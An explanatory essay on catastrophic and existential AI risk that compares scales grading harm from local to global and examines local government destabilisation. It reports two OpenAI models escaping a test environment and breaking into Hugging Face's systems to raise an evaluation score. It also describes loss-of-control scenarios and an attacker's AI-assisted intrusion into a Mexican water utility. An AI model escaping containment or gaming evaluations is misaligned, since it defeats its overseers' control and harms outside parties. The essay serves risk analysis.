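# Catastrophic and existential risks from advanced AI within a decade, and how their severity is graded from local to global

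## The claim and the terms needed to state it

Catastrophic and existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will cause harm ranging from a large disaster to the end of humanity. The systems are general-purpose programs that can write, reason, produce software and, increasingly, operate computers without a person approving each step. Some of the people who build them, along with some academic researchers and elected officials, think this kind of harm could occur within about ten years, which from late 2026 means by 2036. Others find the most severe outcomes far-fetched, or at least much further off. People disagree partly because they state the claim in very different versions, which would need very different evidence to support them.

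### The weak form and the strong form

The weak form of the claim is that AI could seriously harm communities within ten years. A community is a town, city or region, and serious harm is something like a hospital network being offline for a week, or a town council being unable to govern because forged recordings have destroyed all trust in it. The strong form is that AI could end humanity or permanently disempower it within the same ten years. Permanent disempowerment means that people survive but have lost, for good, any meaningful influence over the course of civilisation. Catastrophic harm falls between these two and means deaths, losses or social damage above a stated threshold, which legislators and researchers set at quite different levels.

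The strong claim implies the weak one, since a harm to everybody is a harm to every town, but the reverse does not hold. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, point to the AI Incident Database, a public register of over 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, such as crashes of self-driving cars, hiring software that disadvantaged particular applicants, and leaks of personal data. A hundred thousand entries of the same sort would make the weak claim very hard to deny but would barely change the case for the strong claim, which also requires that the harm reach practically everyone and defeat every attempt at recovery. A stricken town recovers largely because neighbours can lend generators and a national government can send money, whereas an extinction would leave nobody outside to help.

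People who study natural disasters face the same problem. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* distinguishes "extensive" risk, which comes from frequent, low-severity, mostly local events, from "intensive" risk, which comes from rarer and much more severe ones. A long record of flooded cellars helps an insurer price next year's flooded cellars, but it is little help in estimating the chance that a dam upstream will fail, which depends on the dam itself.

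Some evidence bears on both the weak and the strong forms of the claim, including an incident in July 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the open internet, and then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the models were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation, and a second company, Modal Labs, was also a victim. The incident supports the weak claim fairly directly, because systems that can break into one firm's servers can probably break into a county hospital's. It also supports one premise of the strong claim, that AI systems can act against their developers'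 intentions and outside the confinement meant for them. It does not support the premises about reach and permanence, and if anything is evidence against them, since Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI traced the activity to its own tests. A local incident can therefore support the strong claim only through a premise that both forms share, and the remaining premises need separate evidence.

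The same independence means that a sceptic who shows that AI will not end humanity has given no reason to leave a hospital's network unprotected.

### Hazard, harm and the rest, with a river

A town lies beside a river that sometimes floods. The flood is the hazard, meaning an event or activity that could cause harm. Harm is what people suffer if the flood comes, such as drownings, ruined houses and lost wages. Exposure is the people and property in the flood's path, such as 400 houses on the flood plain. Vulnerability is whatever makes those people and houses easier to damage, such as timber walls or the lack of a warning siren. A flood in an empty valley is still a hazard, but it causes no harm because no people or property are exposed to it.

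Severity is how bad the harm is if it happens, regardless of how likely it is. Scope is how many people or how large an area the harm reaches. A flash flood that kills one family is more severe for those it reaches than a flood that dampens carpets in ten thousand households, though its scope is much narrower.

Likelihood is the chance that the harm occurs within a stated span of years, called the risk window. If the river has a 1% chance of flooding the town in any one year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one flood in ten years is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. The phrase "could happen within ten years" applies both to an event with a one-in-three chance and to one with a chance of one in a hundred thousand, so two people who accept that AI could end humanity by 2036 may still disagree about much of what matters for policy.

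*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. If a town has a 1% chance each year of a flood that would cost £20 million, the expected loss is £200,000 a year. If the dam upstream has a 0.01% chance of failing each year, and a failure would cost £2 billion, the expected loss is also £200,000 a year. But the town could rebuild after the flood, while the dam failure might destroy it permanently. The expected loss doesn't show this difference, which is a good reason to grade severity separately before multiplying it by probability.

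The same terms carry over to AI. If the hazard is an agent that can break into computer networks, then exposure is the set of hospitals, banks and waterworks that run on reachable networks, and vulnerability is their unrepaired software and their lack of any way to work by hand. Keeping the terms apart shows where people could intervene. A levee makes the flood less likely, moving houses off the plain cuts exposure, and a siren cuts vulnerability; none of these requires the others. (Bengio and colleagues use "vulnerability" more narrowly, for a flaw in a system that a malicious actor could exploit. A hospital without paper records is vulnerable in the wider sense only.)

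AI hazards differ from a river's floods in that they can involve actors with aims. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, Andrew Reddie and two co-authors use a scheme from national security in which risk depends on threat, vulnerability and consequence, and threat means who acts and why. A criminal with an AI tool, or an AI agent with a goal of its own, can look for the weakest point in a defense and try again after a failure. Past frequencies are therefore a weaker guide to such hazards than to floods.

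### Terms for the systems and for what goes wrong

Advanced AI means general-purpose systems at least as capable as the strongest models of 2026. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of its own actions, such as running programs, reading the results and deciding what to do next, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. There is no agreed test for AGI, so two people can agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Neither form of the claim requires a system to be classed as AGI.

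Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, and it can occur even when the system works as designed. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend, so it can cause harm even when everyone involved means well. Grey and Segerie add a third category, systemic risk, for harms that no single actor intends and no single system causes, such as a slow concentration of power as institutions come to rely on AI. They concede that the categories overlap. For example, if a thief steals a misaligned agent and uses it to attack a power company, the case involves both misuse and misalignment.

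Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues define a loss of control scenario more strictly, as one in which a system operates outside anyone's control *and* there is no clear path to regaining it. The Hugging Face intrusion meets the broad definition, because nobody at OpenAI was directing the agents and the company learned only later what they had done. It does not meet the strict one, because OpenAI afterwards deactivated the research model involved. Bengio and colleagues also describe a passive loss of control, in which no system escapes but people gradually lose control by relying too heavily on AI for important decisions.

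### Three questions inside "how fast"

Disputes about whether any of this could happen within ten years tend to mix three separate questions: when AI becomes capable of doing the harm, how long the harm takes to follow once the capability exists (the lag), and how quickly the harm spreads once it has begun. For the town on the river, these correspond to the day the rain falls in the hills, the two days the crest takes to travel downstream, and the twenty minutes in which the main street floods. A forecaster who correctly predicts when AI will gain the capability can still be badly wrong about how quickly the harm will spread.

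For harm that begins this decade or next, the ten-year claim requires that the year of capability, plus the lag, plus the time the harm needs to spread to the level in question, come to no more than 2036. Suppose one person expects AI able to cripple a country's power grid by 2028, but thinks fifteen years will pass before anyone uses it that way, which gives 2043. Another does not expect the capability until 2034, but thinks some hostile group would use it within months. The first person expects the capability sooner but should reject the ten-year claim, while the second should accept it. Arguing about benchmark scores would not bring them closer to agreement, because their disagreement about the claim comes from their different estimates of the lag. The strong form can come true without humanity being gone by 2036, as long as people can no longer reverse the course of events by then.

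Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* analyses the lag in ordinary economic life using the theory of how innovations spread. It distinguishes four stages: the invention of a method, such as the large language model; its development into products, such as a code editor with AI built in; early adoption; and the slower adaptation of people and organisations. Narayanan stresses that the gap between models and useful products can be large. This is good evidence about how fast firms and governments will change, but it is less clear that it applies to misuse, since an attacker does not have to wait for the victim to adopt anything.

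How fast a failure spreads affects its severity. If a failure takes a month to move from one hospital to the next, the second hospital has time to disconnect its machines, but if it takes a minute, the number of hospitals hit depends mostly on how many run the same software.

### Who makes the claim, and in what words

The best-known version dates from May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of three leading developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario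 Amodei of Anthropic. Leaders from Meta had not signed. The statement concerns the highest level of severity, but it gives no date, probability or account of how extinction would happen. Because it is a judgement about priorities, someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% over a century could sincerely sign it. It is therefore weak support for the claim that humanity might end within ten years.

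In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, went beyond calling for AI risk to be a priority and called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, over 50,000 people endorsed the call, under which the ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

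*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the most recent notable statement, was published by employees of the leading developers on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), copied the list that day and counted 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google.

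The signatories worry about the automation of AI research. If AI systems do most of the work of designing their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, each generation might arrive faster than the last. The signatories see "a real risk" that capabilities then outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems. They add that each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore ask only that the US government support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing the automated development of AI. They do not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who talked to many of them, told Nolan that they "don't want a pause" but do want the option of one.

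In the terms set out above, the 2026 signatories warn of a loss of control and discuss at length when the capability might come. They do not specify how severe the result would be, and the word "extinction" does not appear in their joint text. Some are blunter in their personal comments below it. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that coordination to slow the race is necessary "to survive", while Matthew Rahtz of Google writes of "catastrophic harms" and Laura Weidinger, also of Google, of governance, safety and the public interest. Because the signatories see the work firsthand, their signatures are strong testimony about how near these companies are to automating their own research, but weaker testimony about how societies would cope afterwards, a subject on which an engineer at OpenAI has no special insight.

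In a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on AI safety wrote that much of society's digital infrastructure is at risk if researchers cannot reliably stop models from "going rogue", and that coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Their warning about catastrophe and essential systems goes well beyond the weak claim but falls short of the strong one.

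The main sceptical position is that AI is powerful but will reshape society over decades, through institutions that people still run, and that its dangers are manageable at that pace. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call this position "AI as normal technology", and the Federation of American Scientists has presented it alongside competing views.

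## Scales that grade harm from local to global

Researchers have not settled on a single scale for grading the harm AI might do. Some scales measure harm in deaths and others in dollars, and a few also account for how long the harm lasts or how likely it is. The same event can therefore rank as local on one scale and near the top of another.

An invented event makes the scales easier to compare. An AI agent corrupts the computer records in a region of five million people. Thirty patients die because hospitals cannot find their treatment histories, and households and firms lose $50 billion. The regional government stops functioning because it can no longer pay its staff, collect taxes or prove who owns what.

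### Scope against severity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified harms by scope and severity, on a grid that Grey and Segerie reproduce. A harm's scope is personal if it affects one person, local if it affects a region or a distinct group, and global if it affects all or much of the human population. It is trans-generational if it affects humanity for many generations, and pan-generational if it affects all, or almost all, future generations. Its severity can be imperceptible, endurable (significant harm that does not completely ruin the quality of life) or crushing (death, or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life). Existential risks are pan-generational in scope and crushing in severity.

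On this grid, severity means how badly each affected person is harmed, and scope covers how many people are affected. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a massacre in one village is local and crushing. A harm that is wider than another and at least as severe is worse. But a massacre in one village is more severe than a mild worldwide recession and narrower in scope, so the grid does not rank them. Of the 105 pairs that its fifteen cells can form, 30 are unranked for this reason. This is arguably a strength, because anyone who wants a complete ranking has to state how they weigh scope against severity.

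The regional collapse is local in scope. Its severity is crushing for the thirty patients and endurable for nearly everyone else, and the grid has no rule for grading a harm that affects people so unequally.

Grey and Segerie's scale has three tiers. Individual and local harms stay contained, such as a failure that disrupts one city's traffic. Catastrophic harms are geographically widespread and affect roughly 10% of the world's population, or about 820 million of the 8.2 billion people now alive, but humanity can still recover. Existential harms are those from which humanity cannot recover. The 10% refers to people affected, not people killed, which matters for one of their historical examples, the 1918 influenza. It killed 50 to 100 million people, roughly 3 to 6% of everyone then alive, so it reaches the threshold only if the count includes people who fell ill and survived.

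Grey and Segerie describe today's documented harms as reaching thousands to hundreds of thousands of people, and catastrophic harms as reaching "millions to billions". That leaves a wide gap between a few million people and the 820 million in the 10% test. The regional collapse, which affects five million people, is local by the 10% test but could count as catastrophic by the looser description. Local is the better reading because the damage stops at the region's border.

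### Ladders with numbers on the rungs

Comparing many AI risks requires a scale with finer steps. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts from 37 countries graded 24 risks. The core team, from MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how likely each level seemed within five years. The levels cover ten kinds of harm, four of which appear here.

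| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Infrastructure | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None; minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Brief, localised disruption | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2 Minor | None, but moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | City-wide power cut | Election interference; widespread misinformation |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Several towns lose services; hospitals cannot function | Systematic voter suppression; weakened institutions |
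| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Several cities without power; nationwide internet blackout | Breakdown of institutions and authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Several countries without power | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

No level covers a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion. In the pilot version, the catastrophic level began at $10 billion, but some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. Saeri and colleagues therefore raised the catastrophic minimum to $100 billion but left the severe maximum at $10 billion. They point out this gap, giving a $50 billion loss as an example.

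The regional collapse also falls into this gap, because its $50 billion loss lies between the severe and catastrophic levels. Its thirty deaths and the hospitals that cannot function count as substantial harm. The government's failure is somewhere between substantial and severe, because institutions have broken down but no authoritarian has taken over. MIT FutureTech, the research group that publishes the study's results online, notes that experts were to use the highest level whenever several types of harm were possible. Under that rule, the financial loss determines the grade and the thirty deaths don't affect it. Experts will call the event severe if they round the loss down, or catastrophic, the same grade as a million deaths, if they round it up.

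Taking the highest level is still better than taking an average. An epidemic that killed two million people and did no other harm would score 5 in one column and 1 in the other nine, for an average of 1.4, between negligible and minor. The drawback of the rule is that it doesn't add harms together, so an event that is severe in all ten columns gets the same grade as an event that is severe in one.

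*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses six levels of harm. Its approach draws on nuclear power and spaceflight, where engineers trace the chains of events that could end in an accident and estimate how likely and how harmful each would be. The paper sets its thresholds for deaths by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, starting at 21 (21, 34, 55, 89 and 144), and rounding the results. The first level ends at 21 deaths, rounded to 20, the second at 21 × 34 = 714, rounded to 700, and the third at 714 × 55 = 39,270, rounded to 40,000. Each level is proportionally wider than the one below it, to reflect how AI's effects can cascade through society. Wisakanto and colleagues start at 21 only because it yields practical levels.

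| Level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | Examples given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2 Tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
| 3 Severe | 700 | $7 billion | The 9/11 attacks; Hurricane Katrina |
| 4 Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion (probably meant as $400 billion) | The Iraq War |
| 5 Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
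| 6 Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

The $40 billion figure looks like a misprint. At levels one, two, three and five, the damage threshold is $10 million for every death, which would put level four at $400 billion. The same ratio would put level six at $5,000 trillion, far more than the world's wealth, so a lower figure makes sense there. Hurricane Katrina is given as an example of level three, but it did well over $100 billion of damage, which would be too much for that level if level four began at $40 billion. The unemployment figures in the same table also contain an obvious error, with 12 million people out of work at level four and only 15,000 at level five.

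The regional collapse is "tragic", the second level, when graded by deaths. When graded by losses, it is "devastating" if the printed threshold is right, but "severe" if that figure is missing a zero and should be $400 billion. Wisakanto and colleagues then combine the level of harm with a band of likelihood to get a risk level from 0 to 9. If the collapse had between a 1% and a 10% chance of happening, its losses would score 7 with the printed threshold and 6 with a $400 billion threshold.

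### Persistence, likelihood and evidence

Counts of deaths and dollars don't measure whether anyone can stop the harm once it has begun. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) adds a measure of this, called persistence, but grades only cases in which people lose control of an AI system. It defines severity as how many people a case affects and how badly, and persistence as how hard the case is to interrupt. Interrupting a case requires both keeping the system from taking further harmful actions and halting the process it has already set going. In the regional collapse, an engineer who shuts down the agent has done the first, but the hospitals still have no records.

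Stix and colleagues divide the space between the axes into three degrees. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be. To place real examples they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They converted each cost into a position from 0 to 100 with the formula

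position = 100 × log₁₀(loss in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴),

so that $1 lies at 0 and $550 trillion at 100, and every tenfold increase in cost adds about 7 points. The boundary between a deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion, or 62 points, which they adapted from an American assessment of national risks. The regional collapse comes out at 73, well inside the bounded range. If a criminal had been directing the agent throughout, the collapse would be misuse, and this scale would not apply to it.

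The second axis is weak because Stix and colleagues had no separate measure of persistence. They used the same dollar estimate for both axes, on the grounds that longer blackouts, recessions and banking crises tend to cost more, so every scenario falls on the chart's diagonal. They accept that cost is an imperfect stand-in and invite others to find better measures. The distinction between the axes is a good one, but the chart cannot show the cases where it would be most useful, such as a low-cost harm that nobody can stop or an expensive one that ends by itself within hours.

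In *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale, similar to Torino scale*, Turchin and Denkenberger grade dangers to humanity as a whole in six colours, from white to purple. The scale resembles the Torino scale, which colour-codes the danger from asteroids. Where the probability of a danger is known, the colour stands for a range of probability over the next hundred years, which they may adjust for severity and other factors. Where it is not known, as with AI, the colour stands for the amount of preventive effort the danger calls for. They rate AI red, synthetic biology and full-scale nuclear war orange, natural pandemics and supervolcanoes yellow, and asteroids green.

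The scale is attractive because it lets experts tell the public something useful without inventing a probability. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that little is lost by leaving out the exact probability, because the effort a danger calls for often depends only weakly on it. But if the effort needed determines the colour, citing the colour as a reason for that effort is circular. A colour applies to a type of danger over a century, so the scale cannot grade a single event like the regional collapse. A red rating also does not show whether the danger falls in the first or last decade of that period.

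RAND, an American research organisation, prepared *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) for the US Department of Homeland Security. Its chart of hazards shows the geographic extent of the consequences on the horizontal axis, from regional to global, and the quality of the evidence available for managing the risk on the vertical axis, from low to high. It does not show likelihood. Two of the chart's thirteen ovals are for AI: one for artificial general intelligence that does not share human aims, and one for AI's effects on existing risks such as nuclear war and pandemics. Willis and colleagues caution that the placement and size of the ovals are qualitative.

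The chart's most useful idea is to split one hazard into several ovals. An asteroid about 30 metres across can devastate a city and hits roughly once a century. One of 300 metres can devastate a country and hits about every 100,000 years, and one of 3,000 metres does global damage about every 10 million years. Asteroids as a group therefore have no single place on a scale from local to global, and neither does AI. But AI has no equivalent of diameter by which to grade it. Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence about how likely or how large its harms would be, and little rigorous modelling to make up for the gap.

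The chart has no axis for severity, so the regional collapse would go near the regional end however many people it killed. Its position on the vertical axis would depend on how well people understand such failures. Willis and colleagues use that axis to separate hazards that are ready for detailed planning from those that first need research. In their table of countermeasures, they mark response and recovery as not applicable to AI because the pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. That seems too pessimistic for local harms, since a hospital that keeps paper copies of its records can go on treating patients after losing the electronic ones, whatever caused the loss.

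### Deaths, dollars and governments on one ladder

A scale that grades several kinds of harm implies an exchange rate between them. In the Delphi rubric, the substantial level begins at one death or $1 million, which equates a death with $1 million. The top of the severe level pairs a million deaths with $10 billion, or $10,000 a death, and the bottom of the catastrophic level pairs them with $100 billion, or $100,000 a death. It is hard to see why a death should be worth a hundred times less at one point on the scale than at another. Wisakanto and colleagues keep to $10 million a death over most of their range. At that rate, a million deaths would correspond to $10 trillion, a hundred times the loss at which the Delphi rubric's catastrophic level begins.

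These differences matter more because a risk's grade is the highest level it reaches in any column, so the column with the easiest threshold tends to set the grade. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors, their term for the descriptions that define each level, "might not be equivalent" across kinds of harm. For example, they suggest that authoritarian lock-in, a worldwide dictatorship that nobody can later remove, may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million beside it in the table. They also suspect that some experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss. So when their panel gives most of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm, readers cannot tell how much of that chance is for mass death and how much is for very large financial losses.

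The top level also has no upper limit. The rubric rates both a war that kills two million people and the extinction of humanity as catastrophic, so it cannot separate catastrophic harm from existential harm. Saeri and colleagues rank the risks by averaging the levels, which can give very different risks the same score. A risk with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm averages 3, the same as a risk that is certain to do substantial harm, although the first could cause more than a million deaths and the second would cause at most 99. They also publish the full distributions, which are a better guide.

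Some harms have no column in the table. The study's 24 risks include harm to AI systems, if they can ever suffer. The experts were told to adapt the human rights column for this risk, and found this so difficult that Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their main charts. Grey and Segerie describe another case, in which machines outdo people at every meaningful activity and people live comfortably but without a sense of purpose. That loss could affect everyone on Earth, but it would not appear in a table of deaths, dollars and power cuts.

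A common scale is still useful, because a government with one budget has to compare a fraud risk with a pandemic risk. Saeri and colleagues say, fairly, that they needed a rubric and used the best they could find. They propose a separate Delphi study to settle the anchors. Until someone carries it out, it is safer to quote the levels column by column. The regional collapse is substantial in deaths, between severe and catastrophic in money, and between substantial and severe in its effect on government. This is clumsier than a single word, but it shows where the columns differ. Wisakanto and colleagues similarly sort their results under six headings, including public health and the breakdown of governance, although they also report the single highest risk level.

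### Wide harm and deep harm

A harm that spreads from a region to the world does not necessarily get worse if the total loss stays the same. The $50 billion lost in the regional collapse comes to $10,000 for each of five million people, enough to bankrupt many of them. Spread across everyone alive, the same loss would come to about $6 each. Hardly anyone would think the global loss worse than the local one, but both get the same grade in a column that records only the total.

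If the loss to each person stays fixed instead, a harm is worse the more people it reaches. Taking $10,000 from everybody alive would cost $82 trillion, most of the world economy's annual output. Each person would also recover more slowly, because no unharmed region would be left to send help.

The opposite mistake is to treat a harm as mild because it is local. Under the Delphi rubric, an accident that killed all 20,000 inhabitants of a town would be severe. A worldwide fraud that cost each person $13 would rank one level higher, because the total loss would exceed $100 billion. On Bostrom's grid, the accident is local and crushing, the fraud is global and barely noticeable for most people, and neither ranks above the other. Willis and colleagues sensibly specify how far a catastrophe reaches when they write about the climate, calling 2°C of warming catastrophic on a local to regional scale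 but not globally.

### Slow harm and harm that people can undo

The regional government might return after six weeks, once clerks have rebuilt the registers from bank records, or it might never return. Most people would regard these as very different events. Reversibility affects the grade in only some columns of the Delphi rubric. Environmental damage is graded higher the harder it is to reverse, and authoritarian lock-in is permanent by definition. The grades for money and infrastructure don't depend on reversibility, so a power cut across several cities is graded severe whether it lasts a day or a year.

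The grade given to a slow harm depends on the period over which its losses are added up. If AI-assisted fraud cost a country $8 billion every year, each year's loss would be graded severe. Over five years, the period Saeri and colleagues asked about, the total would be $40 billion, which falls in the gap between levels. Over fifteen years it would be $120 billion, which is catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues also warn that experts may find it easier to picture the thresholds for an attack than for a gradual social or economic change, which could bias their grades.

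A scale could reserve its upper levels for sudden events. In the comments on Turchin and Denkenberger's post, a reader questioned their rating of global warming, and a reply proposed that a global catastrophe should be "more like a one-time event", because otherwise cancer would count as one. Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year, so it would qualify by number of deaths. The restriction makes some sense, because a society that loses people at a steady rate can train doctors and raise children, whereas the same number of deaths in one week could leave nobody to run the hospitals.

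But a rule that admits only sudden events would exclude some of the worst outcomes that researchers fear from AI, such as the gradual passing of decisions from people to machines. Another participant in the same discussion suggested plotting a danger as it rises over time and marking the points past which it escalates irreversibly. This suits slow harms better than either using a single total or excluding them, but it requires someone to recognise those points in advance. In the first week of the regional collapse, an official could count the dead and estimate the losses reasonably well, but could only guess whether the government would return.

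## Local harm and the destabilisation of local government

A local government becomes unstable when it loses any one of four abilities: to deliver basic services, to raise money, to hold elections whose results people accept, or to command enough trust that residents believe its announcements and follow its rules. Ordinary disruption also stops services, but staff can work around it and the government still directs the repair. Destabilisation begins when staff can no longer work around the disruption, or when somebody else has to take over. The harm still counts as local as long as outside help can repair it.

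The malware attack on Suisun City, a Californian suburb of 29,000 people, is a test case for this distinction. Malicious software infected the city's network before sunrise on 7 August 2026 and hit police and fire dispatch. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A crippling cyberattack hit a small California city, shuttering City Hall* (2026), the council declared a state of emergency, City Hall closed for a week, and the city's 911 dispatchers moved to the county's centre in neighbouring Fairfield. The city manager thought restoring every system might take until Halloween. CBS News' *Suisun City fully reopens City Hall weeks after malware incident* (2026) reported in September that the public could use all of City Hall again.

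The attack severely disrupted Suisun City's government but did not destabilise it, because somebody always answered emergency calls and the city ran its own recovery. It came closer to destabilisation than it appears. Years of budget deficits had already brought the city close to insolvency, and a large enough repair bill could have made it insolvent. Its dispatchers also depended on neighbouring Solano County, which was still operating. Infosecurity Magazine's *Suisan City, California, Responds to Cyber Incident* (2026) notes that Coweta in Oklahoma and Washburn County in Wisconsin disclosed attacks in the same week. If one of those attacks had hit Solano County instead, the dispatchers would have had nowhere to go. Officials have not identified the attackers, and the press coverage does not connect the attack with AI.

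### Attacks on municipal services

An attack on a town's services usually starts in the office network, which an intruder enters with a stolen password or through unpatched software. The intruder then maps the network, looks for the most important machines, and tries to cross from the office computers to the operational technology, the equipment that runs pumps and valves. The intruder can stop the water only after reaching this equipment. Each step takes skill and time, and AI can reduce how much of both an attacker needs.

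Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker used commercial AI to take most of these steps in Mexico. Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment from hackers, reports in *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* that the victims included eleven government organisations and a municipal water utility that serves the Monterrey metropolitan area. It reconstructed the utility's case from more than 350 recovered files, most of them scripts that AI had written. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write and run the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for searching networks and collecting passwords, and revised it whenever something failed.

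The attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment, but while mapping the office network, Claude found a server connected to such equipment. It rated the server a valuable target, researched the manufacturer's documentation, and tried long lists of likely passwords on the login page, which asked for only a single password. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the equipment. The damage across the whole campaign was the theft of vast amounts of government data and civilian records, and the utility suffered disruption at most.

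Dragos concludes that AI added speed but no new techniques. The company sells network monitoring, so its advice that utilities need more monitoring should be treated with some caution, but it has little reason to play down the novelty of a threat. Speed still matters to small towns, because an attacker who can map a network in hours instead of weeks can try many more towns, including those that never changed the default password.

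Attackers with no reported help from AI can also get further than this one did. The Los Angeles Times' *California city declares a 'state of emergency' after cyberattack on computer systems* (2026) describes an attack on thirty water systems in Minnesota. It happened during a wave of intrusions that federal agencies suspect Iran-affiliated hackers carried out. Water levels dropped sharply before backup systems came on. Those backups probably did more to limit the harm than any weakness in the attackers' tools.

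### Forged recordings and local trust

Someone fakes a recording of a mayor saying something outrageous and posts it where residents talk to one another. People share it for hours before the town hall can respond. Some residents don't believe the denial when it comes, and a few make threats or turn up to protest. If this happens often enough, genuine recordings lose value as evidence, because an official who took a bribe can call the recording of it fake.

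London went through the early steps of destabilisation in November 2023, when a fabricated recording of the mayor, Sadiq Khan, spread online. In it, he seemed to belittle Armistice Day ceremonies and insist that a pro-Palestinian march on the same weekend take priority. Khan later told the BBC that the recording had nearly caused serious disorder, but the police decided that it was not a criminal offence. It is hard to say how much harm it did, because tensions over the march were already high. The city's government kept working throughout.

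London also has national newspapers and broadcasters that can expose a fake within a day, while many small towns have no local paper. One Suisun City resident who heard about the cyberattack from a friend rang 911 to ask whether it was a hoax, and the dispatcher told her it was real. Meanwhile, a commentator in Houston gave his own account of the attack on YouTube, under a picture of a red skull and an Iranian flag. An attacker who took down a town's phones and website and released a forged message from its mayor would leave residents with very few ways to check whether the message was real. Neither step is difficult any more, though no attack combining them appears to be on record.

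### Lost jobs and lost taxes

A town can also run out of money. This could happen if its largest employer is an insurance company's back office and the insurer replaces most of the staff with AI within a year. Sales tax revenue would fall first as shops lost customers, followed by property tax revenue as house prices dropped. The town cannot cut its debt payments or the pensions it owes, so it would have to cut services instead. If $12 million of its $40 million budget is fixed, a 20% fall in income would mean cutting $8 million from the remaining $28 million, or 29%. The residents who could most easily leave would then do so, and they tend to be those who pay the most tax.

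There is no well-documented case of a town losing its tax base to AI. Grey and Segerie discuss mass unemployment destabilising entire economies, but only as a possibility. The best evidence that the later steps happen comes from older industrial decline. Detroit filed for bankruptcy in July 2013 with debts of about $18 billion, after decades in which carmakers and residents had moved away. Around 40% of its streetlights did not work. The state's governor had already appointed an emergency manager, who took over most of the powers of the elected mayor and council. Detroit therefore meets the definition of destabilisation on services and money, and for a time its voters had little say over who governed them.

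But Detroit's decline took about sixty years, and poor management and the growth of the suburbs contributed to it. A similar decline caused by AI within ten years is most plausible in towns where one employer dominates and its work is mainly handling documents or phone calls. A state government could rescue a few such towns without much trouble, but it would struggle if hundreds needed help in the same year, when its own tax receipts would also be falling.

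### Faulty automated decisions and the Dutch benefits scandal

Officials can do serious damage even with software that is not advanced. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should check by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model treated lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that staff who received a high-scoring file got no explanation of the score.

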